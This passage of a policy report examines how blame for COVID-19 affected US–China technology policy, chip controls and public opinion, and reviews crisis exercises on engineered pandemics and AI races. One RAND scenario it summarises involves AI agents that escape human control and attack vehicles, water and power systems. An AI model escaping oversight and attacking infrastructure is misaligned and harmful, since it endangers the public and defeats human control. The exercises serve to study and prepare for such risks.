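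Other contacts declined during the pandemic, mostly because of travel restrictions. The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 375,000 in 2019 to 290,000 in 2022. The number of Americans studying in China had once been around 15,000 but was about 350 in spring 2023. The Carnegie Endowment reports that most channels between the two militaries broke down. An American participant recalled that officials who met by video only exchanged talking points, because the Chinese officials knew they were being recorded. Talks between senior military commanders resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

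Blame for the pandemic played a larger part in the American withdrawal from WHO. Biden reversed Trump's 2020 decision before it took effect, but Trump gave notice again on his first day back in office in 2025, citing the organisation's handling of a pandemic that "arose out of Wuhan". The United States left in January 2026, while China remains a member, so the two governments no longer share membership of the main body through which countries report outbreaks. In any new crisis, American officials would have less access to information that might disprove a suspicion.

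### Blame and better relations, 2025–26

The strongest evidence against the idea that blame drives technology policy comes from Trump's second term. In April 2025 his administration redirected the government's COVID-19 website to the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), which presents a laboratory accident as the pandemic's true origin. American agencies disagreed about the origin, but the White House had adopted the accusation. It still featured the page on its website in August 2026, two months after Gabbard released her documents on Fauci.

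The US both tightened and loosened its chip controls during the same period. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling Chinese customers the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the earlier controls. It reversed this in July. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. He hosted Xi in September 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad.

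The White House blamed China for the pandemic throughout, so blame cannot explain why it tightened export controls in some months and loosened them in others. Trade talks and lobbying by Nvidia explain the easing better. Trump also had a reason to compromise after Beijing restricted rare earth exports in 2025 and American factories began to run short. The tariffs he announced in April 2025 came within days of the lab-leak page and briefly rose to 145% on Chinese goods, but he justified them by citing the trade deficit and fentanyl trafficking.

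This evidence has limits. The White House directed much of its anger at Americans. Its page begins with criticism of a 2020 scientific paper that public-health officials had cited against the lab-leak hypothesis. Blaming Fauci and the previous administration did not require action against Beijing. Five years had also passed since the outbreak, and most Americans no longer thought about it every day.

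Trump was also unusual in wanting a deal with China more than many of his officials did. His anger over the pandemic let those officials tighten controls for a few months in 2020, but his interest in trade held them back again in 2025. A president who shared their views would not have needed the pandemic to tighten controls, while an undecided one might have given way to them permanently.

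## Surveys and experiments on blame and support for confrontation

In 2020 Trump's anger over the virus probably removed an obstacle to policies that his officials already wanted. Voters could have a similar effect if blame for an outbreak makes them want to punish a rival, because leaders would then have a political incentive to choose tough measures over restraint.

Surveys have found that Americans who blame China for COVID-19 are more willing to confront it. In experiments that gave randomly chosen groups different accounts of the virus's origin, the accounts changed what people believed much more than what they wanted governments to do.

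### American views of China

The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 47% in 2017 to 60% in 2019 and 73% by the summer of 2020, according to Pew Research Center surveys that Lin (2021) cites in *COVID-19 and American Attitudes toward U.S.-China Disputes*. About half of the rise therefore came before the outbreak.

Another series of polls suggests the same. Bulman's *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists* (2022) reports that 45% of Americans had an unfavourable view of China in early 2018, a share that had changed little since 1989. By February 2020, when few Americans had yet caught the virus, it was 67%. During those two years Trump began the trade war, and his officials increasingly described China as a military threat as well as an unfair competitor.

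Americans have turned against a trading partner before without a pandemic. Lin gives the example of Japan, whose cars were taking sales from American factories in the early 1980s. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the Japanese fell from 84% in 1980 to 63% in 1982. Views of China might well have kept worsening after 2019 without the virus, although Lin thinks the pandemic and American leaders' language about it made the decline much steeper.

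Fear of China grew along with dislike. Bulman cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who named China as their country's greatest enemy rose from 11% in 2018 to 45% in 2021. In a separate 2021 survey, 71% said they were worried about a war with China within five years. These polls don't show how much of the fear came from the pandemic, because the trade war, the crackdown in Hong Kong and tension over Taiwan all happened in the same period.

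The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China stayed above 80% in Pew's surveys from 2022 to 2024, then fell to 77% in spring 2025. Views improved slightly even though the CIA had announced about two months earlier that it favoured a laboratory accident as the origin of COVID-19.

Over the same years, more Americans came to believe that the virus came from a laboratory. In spring 2020, about three in ten told Pew that someone had made it in a laboratory. In a YouGov poll in early 2023, about two-thirds thought it had come from a laboratory in China, including 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. The two figures are only a rough guide to the trend, because a virus can escape from a laboratory that did not make it. But by 2023, most voters in either party would already have agreed with a president who blamed a Chinese laboratory.

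### Chinese views of the United States

There is much less evidence about Chinese opinion. In a 2016 Pew survey in China, half of respondents viewed the United States favourably, while 45% called American power and influence a major threat to their country. Foreign pollsters have to work through Chinese firms with official approval, and respondents may hesitate to contradict their government on a subject as sensitive as the origin of COVID-19. The Chinese petition for an investigation of Fort Detrick does not show how common that view is, because only people who agreed with it had reason to sign.

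This gap matters for AI because, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety depends mainly on how much the side that is behind would mind losing. China is behind, but the American studies measure anger in the United States. The most relevant survey would ask Chinese people or officials how an American accusation, or a belief that the United States had caused an outbreak, affected their view of an American victory in AI.

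### Americans who blamed only Beijing

Lin surveyed Americans from 7 to 14 May 2020, when Trump and Pompeo were publicly blaming the Wuhan Institute of Virology. He recruited 1,000 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and kept the 855 who passed three attention checks. He asked which government was responsible for the social, economic and human toll of COVID-19 in the United States.

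| Government blamed | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Chinese | 49% | 36% | 25% |
| Only the American | 19% | 24% | 38% |
| Both | 25% | 34% | 29% |
| Neither | 8% | 5% | 7% |

Lin then asked how the United States should respond to China's expansion in the South China Sea, where China claims waters that other countries also claim or use. The choices ranged from respecting the claim completely to military confrontation. The largest share, 39%, chose sending American ships and aircraft through the area more often, while about 23% chose economic sanctions and 11% chose military confrontation.

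People who blamed only Beijing were more likely to choose the harsher options than people who blamed both governments. Lin adjusted for party, age, education, race, news sources, nationalism and general support for tough foreign policy. After that adjustment, the ratio of people who chose military confrontation to people who would respect China's claim was about 2.6 times as high among those who blamed only Beijing as among those who blamed both governments. The ratio of people who chose sanctions to people who would respect the claim was about 2.2 times as high.

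Blaming only Beijing was also associated with a preference for verbal condemnation, by a factor of about 2.3, but hardly at all with a preference for more patrols. A cautious reading is that people who blamed only Beijing were less willing to accept its claim but disagreed about what to do instead. If blame simply made people more hawkish, support for patrols should have risen as well.

The link with tariffs was weaker. Respondents who blamed only Beijing had about 35% higher odds of choosing a higher tariff on Chinese goods, but the result fell just short of statistical significance once Lin included all his controls.

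#### What the correlation can't settle

Lin presents his result as an association, which could arise in several ways without blame increasing support for confrontation. Existing distrust of China might have led people both to blame it for the pandemic and to want sanctions. Trump's supporters might have taken both opinions from him. Lin's controls for party and nationalism reduce these problems but do not remove them, because two Republicans with the same nationalism score can still differ in how much they dislike the Chinese government.

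Lin's controls could also hide part of a real effect. He asked about the pandemic before he measured support for a tough foreign policy, and one question in that measure was about China's rise. If blame had already made people more hawkish in general, controlling for hawkishness would remove some of blame's effect. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than his figures.

### Experiments with a laboratory story

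Random assignment deals with these problems, because people assigned to different stories should be about equally hostile to China beforehand. For *Framing the Origins of COVID-19*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2020) randomly divided 1,071 Americans on Mechanical Turk into four groups between 29 April and 3 May 2020. One group read nothing, and the other three each read a different short imitation news story. One story traced the virus to animals, another traced it to a Wuhan laboratory, and the third presented both explanations.

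The laboratory story went further than most versions of the lab-leak hypothesis. It described a "human-created virus", mentioned research on biological weapons, and allowed for a deliberate release. It also wrongly placed the Wuhan Institute of Virology about 300 yards from the Huanan market. The laboratory near the market belongs to the city's disease-control centre, and the institute is several miles away. At the end, the researchers told all participants there was no evidence that anyone had engineered the virus as part of a weapons programme.

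Bolsen and colleagues measured belief in a laboratory origin on a scale from 1 to 7. They measured support for penalising China on a similar scale by asking whether China should bear the financial costs of the outbreak and whether governments and organisations should be able to sue it for information. The averages below are calculated from their published coefficients.

| What people read | Belief in a laboratory origin | Support for penalising China |
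|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Animal story | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Laboratory story | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Both explanations | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The laboratory story clearly changed beliefs, by 0.40 points. Bolsen and colleagues found that each extra point of belief in a laboratory origin was associated with 0.63 points more support for penalising China, which they describe as a strong "downstream" effect of belief.

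But the researchers randomly assigned the stories, not the beliefs. Most of the variation in belief came from what people thought before the survey, and the laboratory story accounted for only a small part. Wanting to punish China might have led some people to believe the laboratory explanation, or conservative politics might have produced both the belief and the desire to punish. The 0.63 figure therefore has the same weakness as Lin's result.

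A better test is to compare support for penalties between people who read the laboratory story and people who read nothing, regardless of their beliefs. According to the published coefficients, the change in belief accounts for 0.40 × 0.63, or about 0.25 of a point, and the story made almost no difference among people with the same beliefs (−0.01). The total difference is about 0.24 of a point on a seven-point scale. With groups of about 270 people and answers this varied, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The experiment is consistent with the story having a small effect on the desire to punish, but does not establish one.

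Among people who read both explanations, belief in a laboratory origin was almost as high as among those who read only the laboratory story, but they were no keener to penalise China than people who read nothing. After a real outbreak most people would hear several explanations at once, so this may be the more realistic result.

#### Belief in an accident and views of trade

A few days later, a larger experiment tested whether a story about a laboratory origin would affect opinions on other subjects. For *Narratives and opinion polarization*, Antinyan, Bassetti and colleagues (2024) recruited 3,086 Americans on 7 and 8 May 2020 through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. A third read nothing about the virus's origin. The rest read real news extracts, one based on Fox News and one on CNN, that attributed the virus to either a laboratory accident in Wuhan or a natural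 process. The researchers removed the outlets' names so that readers would respond to the story and not its source.

They asked participants to divide 100 points among four possible causes, with more points for the causes they found more believable.

| Cause | Read nothing | Read the laboratory extracts | Read the nature extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accident | 21 | 33 | 18 |
| Natural process | 62 | 51 | 70 |
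| Weapon | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Other | 9 | 8 | 6 |

People who read the laboratory extracts shifted points from a natural origin to an accident but were no more likely to think that the virus was a weapon. This offers some reassurance to officials who worry that any mention of a laboratory will lead the public to suspect an attack. However, the extracts described human error. Bolsen and colleagues' story hinted at weapons research, but they combined their questions about an accident and a weapon into one score, so their results cannot show whether the story made people more likely to suspect a weapon.

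Before asking about causes, Antinyan and colleagues asked participants whether foreign trade was more of an opportunity than a threat for the American economy after the pandemic. On average, neither the laboratory extracts nor the nature extracts changed the answers, although the nature extracts made people slightly more favourable to science and to action on climate change.

The effect differed between Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states. Among people who had read nothing, views of trade were much the same in both. Reading the laboratory extracts lowered support for trade by 0.17 points on a five-point scale in Republican-leaning states and raised it very slightly in Democratic-leaning states. The gap between them grew by 0.22 points, and a similar gap opened over climate policy.

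These shifts are small. The participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than the American public, and only about a third lived in Republican-leaning states. Antinyan and colleagues think a more balanced sample would have shown a larger effect of the laboratory story, because conservatives were more inclined to believe it. The trade question also didn't mention China, so someone who wanted to punish Beijing with tariffs might still have thought trade with other countries was good.

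If the result holds more widely, an accusation could divide Americans over a remedy even as more of them came to believe the accusation. That division could make joint controls with China harder to adopt. A president can impose chip controls without Congress, whereas a treaty with China on AI or dangerous biology would need two-thirds of the Senate, and so votes from both parties.

#### The phrase "Chinese virus"

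Researchers also tested whether Trump's name for the virus made Americans more hostile to people of Chinese origin. On 25 and 26 March 2020 they gave 1,200 Americans on Mechanical Turk a message about the spread of either "COVID-19" or the "Chinese virus". They then measured how many agreed that Chinese immigrants damaged public health in the United States.

People may be reluctant to admit such an opinion, so the researchers used a list experiment. Some participants saw three unrelated statements and reported only how many they agreed with. Others did the same with those three statements plus the one about immigrants. No one had to reveal which statements they agreed with, but the difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of the share who agreed with the sensitive one.

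The estimate was 14% among people who read "COVID-19" and 19% among people who read "Chinese virus", a difference that could easily be due to chance. The phrase "Chinese virus" seemed to have a larger effect on liberals, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The phrase also did not reduce blame for the federal government. Participants rated the government's fault on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was about 50 in both groups. Conservatives averaged about 30 and liberals about 61.

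Participants had probably heard the phrase many times, since Trump had been using it for more than a week, so one more mention may have had little further effect. The experiment is stronger evidence that political loyalties determine how much people blame their own government than that the phrase was harmless.

### Blame for air pollution in South Korea

South Korea offers a comparison without a pandemic, because people there blame China for air pollution that damages their health. In a 2021 survey, more than 94% of South Koreans held China responsible for the fine dust in their air, and the dust was the most common reason they gave for disliking China, slightly ahead of COVID-19. In *Air Pollution Coverage, Anti-Chinese Sentiment, and Attitudes Towards Foreign Policy in South Korea*, Song (2023) examined whether the news media had contributed to these attitudes. In her sample of 145 news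 stories that linked China to the dust, the share that blamed China rose from about 36% in 2015 to 75% in 2017. Insults to Chinese people were not a distinct theme in South Korean Twitter posts about the dust in 2015, but by 2018 many of these posts contained them.

To see whether such stories caused hostility, Song ran an experiment in March 2022 with 504 South Korean adults. Half read a story that blamed smog from China for a bad day of pollution, and half read one that gave both Chinese and domestic causes. The blaming story had no significant overall effect on how people felt about the Chinese government or the Chinese people. There was weak evidence that it increased dislike of Chinese people among participants in their forties, compared with those in their twenties. It did not make people more likely to see China as a military or economic threat.

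Song also reports that the story sharply reduced support for closer relations with China. This result is unreliable. Only 1.5% of participants, about eight people, wanted closer relations. To have enough cases to analyse, Song added 46 artificial respondents generated from the real ones, and the size of the effect depends heavily on them.

Her account of the South Korean government's response is more useful for the question of joint controls. In 2018 about 270,000 people signed a petition demanding that the government seek a remedy from Beijing. President Moon Jae-in described the pollution as partly domestic and partly Chinese, and the two governments agreed to set up a joint centre for environmental cooperation. The dispute continued the following year, when a Chinese spokesman denied that China was the source and conservative groups protested outside the Chinese embassy in Seoul.

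Public anger therefore led to a joint institution in this case, even though many of the angry people thought cooperation was the wrong response. South Korea had strong reasons to cooperate, because China was its largest trading partner and had more influence over North Korea than any other country. The United States has less to lose from a confrontation with China, and more ways to hurt it. Anyone can also measure dust as it arrives, whereas an investigator tracing a virus would need records that the accused government holds.

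### Fear of war and support for trade

Blame for an outbreak could also change policy by making people afraid of the rival. Political scientists disagree about how that fear affects support for trade. Some think people will want to cut trade because it makes the rival richer and its army stronger. Others think people will want to keep trading, or trade more, because countries that depend on each other are less likely to fight, an idea known as the commercial peace.

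Bulman tested the two theories on the tariffs that Trump imposed on China in 2018. In late 2021 he surveyed 1,016 people chosen to represent the American public and another 1,015 on Mechanical Turk. He asked the Mechanical Turk group how their support for the tariffs had changed since 2018. People who feared a war with China, or who thought a new Cold War had begun, were more likely to say their support had fallen. People who disliked China also reported falling support, contrary to what Bulman had expected.

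Bulman then asked half of the second group to read a statement that countries that trade more are less likely to go to war. This reduced support for the tariffs overall but had little effect on people who were already worried about China. He concludes that these people had already thought of the idea themselves.

His main result depends on people remembering what they thought more than three years earlier, and some may have adjusted their memories to fit their present views. Those who said they had turned against the tariffs may also have had economic reasons. But there is a precedent from the first Cold War, when Americans favoured more trade with the Soviet Union by about two to one in the 1950s and six to one in the 1970s.

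Bulman's result would be a poor guide to opinion on AI chips, because tariffs cover ordinary goods such as furniture and clothing. He cites a 2017 experiment by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Nikhil Gaikwad, whose participants rejected trade when they learned it would strengthen an adversary's military. Officials defend the chip controls for the same reason. A frightened public could therefore want both lower tariffs and tighter chip controls.

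### From public opinion to AI policy

None of these experiments asked about AI. Lin's question about sanctions and Bulman's questions about tariffs come closest, but opinions on tariffs may not carry over to AI policy. By May 2019, 83% of Americans had heard at least a little about the tariffs on China. Rules on who may rent computing power in a Malaysian data centre are far less well known, so most people would probably take their view of them from a party or leader they trusted. Blame for an outbreak might then give officials more freedom to tighten such rules without creating any public demand for them.

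In a direct test, researchers would describe the same imaginary outbreak to people in both countries but vary its cause, such as an infected animal, a laboratory accident, an attack, or a terrorist who had used the rival's AI model. They would then ask whether people support chip controls, a faster national AI programme and joint inspections of laboratories. Comparing the accident with the attack would show how much intent matters. The terrorist version would show whether people blame the rival for enabling an attack or see a danger that both countries share.

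#### Online volunteers and imaginary choices

Most participants in the American studies were paid volunteers recruited online. Such samples are useful for comparing randomly assigned groups, since the groups should be similar, but much less useful for estimating how many Americans hold an opinion. For example, Lin found that 11% of participants favoured military confrontation in the South China Sea, but the share of the public that did could be different.

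The participants' choices also had no real consequences, so someone who ticked "military actions" in a nine-minute survey did not have to consider casualties, a Chinese response or higher prices. Lin calls that option almost impossible for the US government to choose, and included it to measure how hostile people felt. The figures may overstate what the public would accept once a confrontation had begun.

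Timing could bias the results in either direction. The three American COVID-19 experiments and Lin's survey ran between late March and mid-May 2020. Participants were living through lockdowns, the death toll was rising, and Trump was campaigning for re-election, so they may have been angrier than people would be in a calmer year. But most American deaths from COVID-19 came later, and most participants still thought the virus had a natural origin. An outbreak that investigators had traced to a weapons programme could cause a kind of anger that no one in these studies felt.

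Reading one story for a few minutes is also a weak stand-in for months of news coverage and speeches, as Antinyan and colleagues note about their own results. Repeated accusations could have a larger effect, or people could stop paying attention to them.

#### What leaders do with public anger

Leaders respond to public opinion to some extent. Lin cites survey experiments by Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo, who found that policymakers in Israel and the United States were more willing to support military force when they learned that their citizens favoured it. Lin also warns that a president who blames China to excuse his own mistakes may face pressure from his supporters to act on the accusation.

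Leaders also shape opinion. Bulman found that Trump's tweets about China that used words such as "military", "threat" and "enemy" increased from early 2019, about a year before searches for news about a "Cold War" surged. Pompeo reportedly considered his biggest contribution to be persuading Americans to think about Chinese ambitions for global supremacy and not only about trade. If leaders teach the public to fear a rival, polls that find fear are weak evidence that the public is pushing its leaders.

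In 2020, senior American officials agreed on the Huawei chip rule more than a month before Lin, Bolsen and Antinyan surveyed people about punishing China or about trade. Public anger can therefore at most have reassured Trump that the rule would be popular.

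## Crisis exercises and war games

The surveys asked people what they wanted their government to do, but the respondents had no responsibility for the result. In a crisis exercise, current or former officials play leaders who have to decide what to do. Most are tabletop exercises, in which players receive fictional briefings and news reports, argue about how to respond, and then learn how the crisis has developed. In a war game, teams also act against each other.

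Organisers can learn from an exercise which decisions come up, what information leaders ask for and what they overlook, but not how likely any event is. If terrorists cause the pandemic in ten exercises out of ten, that is because the designers chose terrorists. The players' decisions are better evidence because nobody scripts them, but players respond to the briefings they get and do not face the consequences of a war they start. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, make the modest claim that games are useful for exploring a problem when analysts do not yet know which factors matter.

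### Deliberate outbreaks

The best-known outbreak exercise is Dark Winter, held at an American air base in June 2001. According to CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*, 12 current and former senior officials played members of the National Security Council. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* describes a smallpox outbreak that began in Oklahoma City as tension rose in the Taiwan Strait and a crisis developed in south-west Asia. Within two weeks of the first cases, 16,000 people in 25 states had caught the disease, vaccine was running out, and federal and state authorities were in conflict.

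Late in the exercise, the players heard that an Iraqi defector had accused Iraq of arranging the release of the virus through intermediaries. No physical evidence supported him, and play ended before anyone had confirmed his claim. The exercise therefore illustrates well how leaders might have to consider war on one person's word, but it is poor evidence of what they would decide.

A few months after Dark Winter, officials suspected Iraq of sending the anthrax letters. James Woolsey, a former CIA director who had played that role in the exercise, was among those who publicly raised the possibility. He had distrusted Iraq for years, so the exercise probably did not give him the idea. But a scenario can make one suspect seem more plausible than others, especially if officials rehearse it shortly before a real attack.

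In the main exercises since then, the attacker has been a group without a government behind it.

| Exercise | Scenario | Players | When they learned the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Storm, 2005 | Smallpox in Istanbul, Frankfurt and Rotterdam, then the United States | Former ministers and officials from Europe and North America, as heads of government | During the one-day exercise, when a jihadist group claimed responsibility |
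| Clade X, 2018 | An engineered virus kills 150 million people | Former American officials and politicians, as the president's advisers | Partway through, when they learned of a group that wanted to shrink the world's population |
| Munich Security Conference, 2021 | An engineered monkeypox virus kills 271 million people | Senior figures from health, government and business in several countries | About a year into the imagined pandemic |
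| Munich Security Conference, 2025 | An engineered enterovirus kills 60 million people | 14 specialists in AI, biology, health and security | Four weeks after the first briefing |

Suspicion of a state did not drive the main decisions in any of these four exercises. The designers had given players an enemy that nobody wanted to defend, so they could concentrate on travel, vaccines and hospitals. Even so, Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* reports that countries in Atlantic Storm were reluctant to share vaccine, although nearly all were allies. Two rivals that suspected each other of causing the outbreak would probably share even less.

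The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) ran both Munich exercises with the conference's organisers. The 2021 scenario came closest to one in which a country could be accused of enabling an attack, because the terrorists had engineered the virus in a foreign laboratory with lax safety and weak oversight. The organisers' recommendations covered earlier warning and a new way to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin, but not how the victims' governments should treat the country where the laboratory was.

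The fictional outbreak in that exercise began in May 2022, the same month that mpox (formerly called monkeypox) began to spread through Europe and North America. The general in charge of Russia's biological defence troops cited the exercise as evidence and called on WHO to investigate American-funded laboratories in Nigeria. The match in dates was a coincidence, but it let him support his accusation with a published document.

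Leaders may also disagree about how hard to look for a culprit. In an earlier NTI exercise, about an outbreak that began in the fictional country of Vestia, health and security officials had trouble working together on attribution. NTI reports that the players were divided over whether to devote attention and resources to finding the perpetrators in order to deter future attacks. A health minister with full hospitals might well want to postpone a search that a defence minister could not put off.

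#### The 2025 Munich exercise

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the first Munich exercise to focus on AI and biology. In the scenario, cases of paralysis appeared at once in several cities in an invented country, Ankovia, and scientists soon saw signs of genetic engineering. Authorities later traced the virus to KILL-9, a wealthy local group with trained virologists that had posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy DNA and equipment. Its members expected to survive on a self-sufficient rural compound. They had used one AI tool to predict the shapes of proteins, another to design DNA fragments for assembly, and a third to predict how a virus would interact with human proteins.

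The players agreed that this could happen and that existing security arrangements could not cope with it. Their preferred remedy was managed access, which requires people to show a legitimate purpose before using the most powerful biological AI tools. One player suggested that AI would mainly help terrorists attack and governments defend, since a government that wanted biological weapons would already have the experts. If so, the United States and China have a common interest in keeping such tools from small groups.

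But the scenario could not test whether that common interest would last after one country accused another. Severance and colleagues describe the three AI tools by what they did, without assigning them to a country. In the last stage, the players became members of an international commission of inquiry. In a real crisis, the United States and China would first have to agree to set up such a commission.

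### Games about the AI race

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they helped design. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Teams decide where to direct their AI research and choose up to two other actions, such as spying or signing a treaty. These actions can be secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

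In "quite a few" of the games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying that technology. In a typical case, China and Tencent discover that Alphabet is close and launch a cyberattack to halt the project or steal it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the losing side feels justified because nothing guarantees its independence once its rival has such a system. Several games ended badly because of these attacks, even though teams had done good work on AI safety.

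In the formal race model, a desperate runner-up can only drop its precautions, so the game adds a second danger. Blame for an outbreak could plausibly make that danger worse. A government that believed its rival had let a pathogen kill its citizens would have little trust in that rival's promise to leave it alone after winning the AI race. This is an inference, because none of the published results come from games in which an outbreak set off the crisis.

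The game's rules also encourage conflict. States can win by building up military or cyber power, and players in the last turn have no future relationship to protect. The facilitators who ran the game also wrote the analysis, and they filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They do not report how many games ended in an attack. Their evidence is enough to show that intelligent players often find such an attack reasonable, but not to estimate how often a real government would.

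A related RAND exercise concerned a Chinese crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people at most intellectual tasks. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players who thought the first to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures. That fits the argument that much of the harm comes from believing there will be a permanent winner.

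#### How players portrayed China

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players portrayed China as at least as diligent as the United States about AI safety, and usually as more consistent, because American policy could change after an election. Teams playing companies were less careful than either government. When a company or state was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator almost always offered it the option to delay over safety concerns, but no team ever chose to.

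This result is weak evidence about China. Most of the players were from Europe or the United States, and many worked on AI or were training to. The facilitators noticed that players were more comfortable in Western roles, and doubted that playing a role confidently meant playing it accurately. A British researcher who worries about AI safety might play a careful Chinese leader simply because the researcher would want to be careful in that position. But the result shows that not all informed Westerners assume China would be the reckless one, an assumption the case for racing often requires.

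Few sessions of the games produced a pact to slow down or build the technology together, and when the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, usually at least one cheated. The best outcomes came when teams built trust early and agreed on strict verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that governments sometimes acted firmly on safety at the start and then lost interest. They suggest that only a serious accident might renew that interest. An outbreak involving AI could do so, unless the two governments spent the following months accusing each other.

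### When nobody knows who did it

RAND has run a series of two-hour exercises in which players act as the president's most senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one closest to an engineered pandemic, which was run ten times with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus made with AI is accidentally released while several governments and private groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. That second preference matters for relations with China because restrictions on models work better if Chinese developers follow them too, while a country can start going after dangerous people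 with its own intelligence agencies. The capability the players wanted most was better disease surveillance and early warning.

The exercise by Smith and colleagues is the clearest test of how policy changes when the suspect changes, although it starts with a cyberattack rather than a pandemic. The attack takes over vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players do not know who is responsible until the second half, when they learn that AI agents have escaped human control.

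In all four sessions, players argued about whether China was involved. If it was, they considered the attack an act of war that called for an assertive response, including steps to pre-empt a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. When players were unsure who was responsible, those who feared further attacks leaned towards more aggressive action.

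#### One outbreak, three suspects

The 2025 Munich scenario can show what this would mean for a pandemic. On the day of the first briefing, 13 countries have a total of 54,712 known cases and 821 deaths, the virus looks engineered, and no treatment works. Suppose the US National Security Council meets that day. The first column below extends what RAND's players said about a Chinese attack. The other two are inferences, partly from what the players said about terrorists.

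| Decision | Suspect is a Chinese army laboratory | Source unknown | Suspect is a group that used a Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces near Taiwan | Reinforce quickly | Small, visible steps to deter anyone from exploiting the crisis | No change |
| Sharing virus samples and vaccine research with China | Stop, or share very little | Continue | Expand, since China may have information about the group |
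| AI chips | Tighten controls at once | No change | Pressure from Congress to tighten, although Washington wants the developer's help |
| Request to Beijing | Admit inspectors and account for the release | Report cases and share genomes | Test the model, trace its users and limit future releases |

The third suspect is the hardest for Washington, because officials would probably try to cooperate with China against the group while treating the company that published the model as an accomplice and punishing it. Chinese officials would have little reason to hand over test results while their companies were losing access to chips.

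RAND's published exercises contain no such case in biology. The closest is a European exercise described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Senior German, Dutch and French officials play cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals use a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

A wrong guess in either direction would be dangerous. By the second briefing, four weeks later, the Munich scenario has 363,333 cases and 9,715 deaths, with cases doubling about every ten days. If Washington had acted on the first column, it would have gone a month without Chinese samples or vaccine research, with both countries' forces on alert, before learning that KILL-9 was responsible. If a Chinese laboratory had been responsible, continued sharing might have helped the Chinese government hide the evidence.

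Four weeks is also optimistic. Evidence in KILL-9's compound confirmed the group's guilt. Without such evidence, an investigation can take years, as the anthrax case did. Real leaders would probably stay in the middle column for much longer than the players did.

Players in RAND's exercise looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting power and water systems. In an outbreak, these steps would include making ventilators, starting vaccine work and asking AI companies in every country to preserve their records. They would save more lives in the first month than any response aimed at a culprit. Players in all four sessions also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI.

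### Who designs the exercises and who plays

People already worried about the danger being simulated designed or funded most of these exercises. Lakoff's *Unprepared* describes Dark Winter as a teaching tool that biodefence advocates developed to convince officials of a threat whose likelihood was almost impossible to assess. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded the 2025 Munich exercise and is among the donors behind RAND's series, though RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. Still, nobody funds an exercise in which the outbreak turns out to be natural and the accusation proves false, although that would be one of the most useful cases to rehearse.

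Chinese officials rarely take part in these exercises. Two of the 14 participants in the 2025 Munich exercise came from Chinese institutions: Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and Brian Tse, who founded the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Neither represented the government. George Gao, then head of China's disease-control centre, took part in Event 201, an American-run exercise, in October 2019, but its fictional coronavirus came from animals, so the scenario did not involve blaming a laboratory.

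RAND's players were mostly Americans acting as American officials, and China appeared only in their briefings and arguments. A real Chinese government would answer an accusation within hours, perhaps with one of its own. It might also offer samples, and the Americans would have to decide whether to trust them.

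## Attempts at joint controls on biology and AI

Rivals have sometimes agreed on joint controls after a shared scare, mostly when negotiators had already done the groundwork and signing required little trust. The US–China talks of 2026 have so far produced a dialogue on AI and a promised channel for reporting AI incidents, but no limits on either country's laboratories or AI models.

### When danger has brought rivals together

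The best-known case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Their leaders had only slow, unreliable ways to bargain, and one letter from Nikita Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the first hotline. In August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

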